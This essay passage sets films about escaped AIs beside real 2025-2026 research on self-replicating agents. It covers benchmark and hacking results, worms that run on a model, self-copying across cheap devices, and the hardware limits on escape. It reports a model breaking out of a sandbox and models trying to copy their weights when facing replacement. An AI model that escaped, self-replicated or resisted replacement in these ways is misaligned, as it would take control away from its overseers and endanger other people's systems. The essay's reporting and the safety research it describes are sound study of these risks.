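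Two other considerations are weak. Will restores forests and rivers, but the plot gives little sign that he is heading for space. Baum also groups the internet with all other electronics, but a world that lost only its internet could still leave the Earth, since astronauts landed on the Moon in July 1969, three months before the first message crossed the ARPANET. Will's own happiness adds little to a total this large, since he is only one mind.

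If the loss is temporary, humanity can try again, with some chance *q* of reaching the good future. A delay of a few years or even centuries is trivial next to billions of years, so destroying Will is right if *q* is greater than *p*. This depends on people handling AI better the second time, which isn't among the seven considerations. Baum thinks they probably would. They would also have to get through the collapse without a war that made recovery impossible.

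Max and Evelyn could not know how long the blackout would last. Suppose *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.9. If the worst outcome is worth 0, they should release the virus only if they are at least two-thirds sure that electronics will come back. If the worst outcome is worth −1, both for Will and for the second attempt, they need to be only one-quarter sure. So the worse a bad AI could be, the easier it is to justify the virus.

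The film's opening suggests that the collapse is temporary. Some places have electricity and telephones, the factories still stand, and the people who ran them remember how. By Baum's rule, then, destroying Will was probably right, as long as people learn from it. The rule gives almost no weight to those who die when hospitals, water pumps and food deliveries stop, which TV Tropes supposes would be millions, because it compares them with the whole future of civilization. Anyone who gives more weight to people already alive would need a much stronger case against Will before releasing the virus.

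### The scientists' article

The physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell used the film's release to warn the public about AI. Their article, *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (2014), came out around the opening weekend. The British newspaper The Independent published it on May 1 as *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence*.

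Hawking and colleagues warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be our "worst mistake in history." No law of physics prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than a human brain. Machines that surpassed people could repeatedly improve their own design, as the mathematician Irving Good had argued in 1965. Such machines might end war, disease and poverty, but they might also outsmart financial markets, manipulate leaders and develop weapons that people could not understand. The effects of AI would depend in the short term on who controlled it and in the long term on whether anyone could control it.

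They compared humanity to people who hear that a superior alien civilization will arrive in a few decades and reply that they'll leave the lights on.

The article takes very little from the plot. It says events might go differently from the film, and it never discusses uploading, air gaps or how a machine would get out. Its argument doesn't need an escape, because a machine that outsmarts financial markets is presumably already connected to them. Many AI systems since then have been connected to the internet from the start.

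In separate comments on the film, Russell called some of its technical details "a non-starter" but thought superhuman AI quite possible. He said AI researchers should take seriously the possibility that their work might succeed, as nuclear physicists and genetic engineers had done before them. His comments support the film's warning, but they don't make Will's departure by satellite more plausible.

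The four scientists complained that hardly anyone was doing serious research on the risks outside four nonprofit institutes that they named. They weren't neutral, since one of these was the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, and CSER's *Complacency in the face of AI risk* introduces Hawking, Russell and Tegmark as the centre's advisors. Still, the complaint was fair in 2014, when the four institutes together had perhaps a few dozen researchers.

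## Escape stories and working AI systems, 2015 to 2026

Nine years after *Transcendence*, the director Christopher McQuarrie made an escaped AI, the Entity, the villain of two *Mission: Impossible* films, *Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) and *The Final Reckoning* (2025). The Entity starts as a cyberweapon that a government is testing against a new Russian submarine, the *Sevastopol*. It tricks the crew into sinking the submarine with their own torpedo, then disappears into the world's networks.

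The Entity's makers meant it to live in other people's computers, like the kernel in *True Names*, and only its orders limited it to one submarine. It is less clear which link it escaped through. Seawater blocks most radio, so a submerged submarine can receive only a few hundred bits per second and can't reply on the same channel, which is close to an air gap. The simplest explanation is that the makers still had a copy on land, but then it is odd that everyone in the films is hunting for the key to the chamber in the wreck that holds the Entity's original source code.

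Once free, the Entity can get into banking, intelligence and defense systems, though McQuarrie is vague about which computers it runs on. It can also imitate people's voices, so intelligence agencies make it official policy to copy their records onto paper, and they go back to machines with no network connection. Paper also helps in *True Names*, but only by luck, when a few old files expose the Mailman. The Entity uses people for physical work, first a killer named Gabriel and later a doomsday cult.

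In the second film, the Entity takes over one country's nuclear weapons after another and demands access to a data bunker in South Africa, where it plans to survive the war. P-1 also wanted a secure home, and Skynet in *Terminator 3* should have wanted one. The heroes exploit this need by infecting the Entity with a virus and tricking it into entering a small removable drive instead of the bunker's mainframe. A thief named Grace then pulls the drive out.

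Trapping the Entity on a drive gets rid of it only if, like Jobe in *The Lawnmower Man*, it moves without leaving copies behind. The drive is believable, because by 2025 a portable drive the size of a pack of cards could hold several terabytes, more than most AI models take up.

### Online from the first day

McQuarrie finished filming *Dead Reckoning* in 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Many models now have no air gap like the one around PINN in *Transcendence*. Companies connect them to the web and to programming tools on the day of release, because customers want them to do work there.

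A network connection alone doesn't let a model escape. A person using an AI agent usually runs only a small program that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. The model's weights stay in the AI company's data center, and the agent stops if the company stops responding to the program's requests. A language model also can't normally read its own weights, but *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) explains that an agent with access to the weight file could copy it and start another instance of itself.

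Air, Volkov and colleagues note in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos once got out of a sandbox, a closed test environment, by finding and exploiting real flaws. It exceeded its permitted limits, but its weights stayed where they were.

Open-weight models change the escape plot more. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released the weights of its Kimi K3 on July 27, 2026, and anyone can download, modify and run them, as Yicai's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reported.

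A model like Kimi K3 has nothing to escape from. Moonshot couldn't recall it, and destroying one runaway copy would leave all the others, most of which people downloaded on purpose. A story about Kimi K3 would have to be about a copy that keeps running with nobody in charge, which is closer to Daniel Suarez's *Daemon* than to *The Lawnmower Man*.

### Storing a model and running one

A trillion weights at one byte each make a terabyte, which takes about 2.2 hours to send at a billion bits per second. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Moonshot AI's description of the model, *Kimi K3*. Moonshot stores them in a 4-bit format, or about half a byte each, as hfviewer's *Kimi K3, previewed* (2026) notes. Willison (2026) gives the size of the download as 1.56 terabytes, which would take about three and a half hours to send at a billion bits per second, or about a week over a home connection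 that uploads 20 million bits per second.

This is about 270 times the memory that P-1 controlled, but less than a hundredth of the Mailman's size. Will Caster's ten minutes of satellite time would still have been far too short to send it, but a program with a fast connection could send itself overnight.

Running the model is much harder than storing it. The H100, a processor that many AI companies use, has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so K3 would need 20 of them just to hold its weights. At the typical H100 price of $25,000 or more, the set would cost at least half a million dollars. K3 uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for each token (a word or part of a word), but the selection changes from token to token, so all of them have to be quickly accessible.

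An ordinary computer could in principle keep the weights on its disk and read the ones it needed. It would have to read about 58 gigabytes for each token, which would take about 12 seconds on a fast drive that reads 5 gigabytes per second. A thousand-word answer would take more than four hours. The Mailman wrote letters at about that pace, so Vinge's picture of a large mind on inadequate hardware is still realistic.

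### Tests of self-copying

In 2025 Sid Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published RepliBench. It divides self-copying into four parts (obtaining resources, getting hold of model weights, installing a model on a new machine and staying there) and tests models on 20 families of tasks. In 15 of the 20 families, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A model can meet that standard with a success rate of only 7 percent per attempt. Models struggled to pass the identity checks of cloud computing companies and to set up copies that would keep running. RepliBench scored each task separately, so no model had to copy itself from start to finish.

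Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested the whole process. Their agent started on a machine that held the files of an open-weight model, and a second machine ran a deliberately vulnerable website. The agent had to break into the second machine, copy the weights and supporting software to it, and get the copy running. An attempt counted as a success if the copy answered requests.

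The Chinese open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B managed this in 19 percent of the runs in which it didn't refuse the task, and the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B in 33 percent. The researchers also tested several generations of Claude and GPT models:

| Model | Released | Runs without a refusal | Working copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 of 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37 of 43 | 6 (16%) |
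| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 36 of 40 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 47 of 50 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 85 of 127 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 36 of 82 | 12 (33%) |

The trend is steep, and both companies have released stronger models since. But the Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied Qwen's. The 81 percent measures how well Claude can install another company's model on a machine it has broken into, which would not create a copy of Claude outside Anthropic.

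The models had more trouble copying themselves to the target than breaking into it, whereas escape stories usually put the drama in the break-in. Qwen3.5-122B took full control of the target in 64 percent of its runs, but it found the model files to send in only 26 percent. One smaller Qwen model took control in 36 percent of its runs and never produced a working copy.

Air and colleagues then had working copies attack further machines. They restarted each step from a copy that had worked, and Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9 percent of runs at the second step and 6 percent at the third. If the rates had stayed the same without those restarts, about one attempt in a thousand would have completed all three steps.

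In a separate demonstration, however, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a rented machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, after a single instruction and with no further human help. The researchers then stopped it. Each copy could run without the one before it, so switching off the machine in Canada would no longer have ended the experiment.

In some successful runs of the main test, the agent downloaded the public copy of the weights from the internet instead of sending them. Slow network lines should have kept P-1 and Jobe from escaping, but they matter less to a program that can download most of itself at its destination.

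### Worms that run on a model

A month after the Palisade study, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) described a worm that works out a different attack for each machine. Its reasoning is done by open-weight models running on the computers it has taken over, so each new infection costs the attacker nothing, as with Benford's VIRUS.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the researchers ran the worm fifteen times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines. It copied itself to 20.4 of them on average and reached as many as seven generations. Not every host had to be able to run a model, because those with suitable processors could run it for the rest.

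The new worm took a week, much longer than Slammer's ten minutes, but a single patch stopped Slammer. The new worm used public security warnings to exploit three flaws that became known only after its model's training ended. Defenders could no longer count on one repair to work everywhere, as they had in 1988.

The test was also easier than a real attack. The researchers had made the network vulnerable on purpose. They built in ways to contain the worm and did nothing to help it hide. Defenders could still block its routes by isolating infected machines, cancelling stolen passwords and installing patches.

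Both experiments relied on expensive processors. Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic asked in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 2026) whether a worm could run without them. They bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes at about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for a model with 26 billion weights, so they split one across all 15. It produced 0.39 tokens per second, or a thousand words in just under an hour.

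They also tested whether an agent could spread through eight simulated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. It reached seven in the fifth, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese account of the work. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that smaller models could do individual steps but couldn't string them together. When earlier copies left notes for later ones, which served much the same purpose as P-1's history file, the smaller models' success at setting up a model rose from 45 percent to as much as 84 percent.

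GLM-5.2 didn't copy itself in this test. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as deploying a complete working replica, including the weights, on other machines without human supervision. GLM-5.2 stayed on a separate server because the simulated devices were too small for it, and it installed a different model, with 8 billion weights, on them. The devices also had an open connection that required no login, and Zhou and Freeman acknowledge that this makes their result an upper bound. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) quotes their admission: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator."

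They nevertheless expect small models to match GLM-5.2 at this task by the end of 2026 if the models keep improving at the past rate. That is a rough extrapolation, and current small models can be very unreliable. Saxton ran a model with a billion weights on the cheap computer that controls his house and gave it a list of three devices it could use. It tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and doesn't exist.

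### Early sign or misleading plot?

Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade and co-wrote its study, believes that before long "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI" because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* contrasts his view with that of Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist who compares many of the test environments to "soft jelly" and expects much less to happen on a company network with even moderate monitoring. News reports leaned toward Ladish's view. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self replicate onto new machines* (2026) repeated the researchers' claim that autonomous self-replication is no longer hypothetical.

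Skeptics in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* note that one model in the Palisade test was about 119 gigabytes, and that transfers that large should stand out on a monitored network. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at a business school, called Palisade's agent "a worm with a planner attached." Jeff Watkins, an AI consultant, thinks a model as powerful as Claude Mythos couldn't feasibly copy itself now because it needs too much hardware, and he worries more about criminals using agents for ordinary break-ins.

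The hardware is a stronger objection than the traffic. The computers that can run a large model mostly belong to organizations that work with such models and routinely move 119-gigabyte files, so a transfer of that size is less likely to stand out. But twenty idle H100s are rare and expensive, and whoever pays for them will want to know what they are doing. P-1 falsified its hosts' accounts to hide this kind of use.

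Hardly anyone would notice a worm on TV boxes, by contrast, and no central switch could turn it off, but it would have little computing power. Kimwolf, a real botnet made up largely of such devices, had more than two million of them at its peak. According to 华尔街见闻, that many boxes running a small model could do about as much work as 40 H100s, which fit in five ordinary AI servers. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to double over a period of days. If it doubled every three days, a worm that started on one box would need about nine weeks to reach two million, assuming nobody interfered.

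For now, a runaway program can run on fast computers or on computers whose owners don't monitor them, but not on computers that are both. In the stories it usually has both advantages. Skynet runs on home computers and outwits the Pentagon, and the Entity is everywhere and never short of processors. The gap between the stories and real systems will narrow if small models keep improving, since a better model can do more with the same 0.39 tokens per second. It won't close soon for the largest models, which Nolan reports may have more than five trillion weights and have to run in data centers, where their developers can shut them down.

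Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux project, objected that Anthropic had "engineered" its experiment to succeed and still hadn't shown self-replication. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) lists similar criticism from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, while Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School took the work as a reminder to watch for such thresholds. Kurtzer is right that the experiment didn't show self-replication, but a test that removes obstacles can still show which ones are left. Here, those were the missing login and the small models' mistakes, and neither is much of a barrier on cheap devices that nobody updates.

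The companies have made self-replication less central to their safety rules while the scores have been rising. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic once treated self-replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards but dropped that trigger in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays a release.

Kurtzer also complained that the researchers had told the programs to spread. Palisade's researchers had done the same, so none of these experiments shows that a model would try to spread without being told to. Air and colleagues summarize some separate evidence on that question. In one study, models that learned they were about to be replaced sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server. In another, more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they were running a service under pressure. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes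 a similar test, in which an automated process keeps shutting down the services that an agent is supposed to keep available. An agent that makes extra copies of itself in that test may only be doing its job too thoroughly, like the Mailman, and not acting out of a fear of dying, like P-1.
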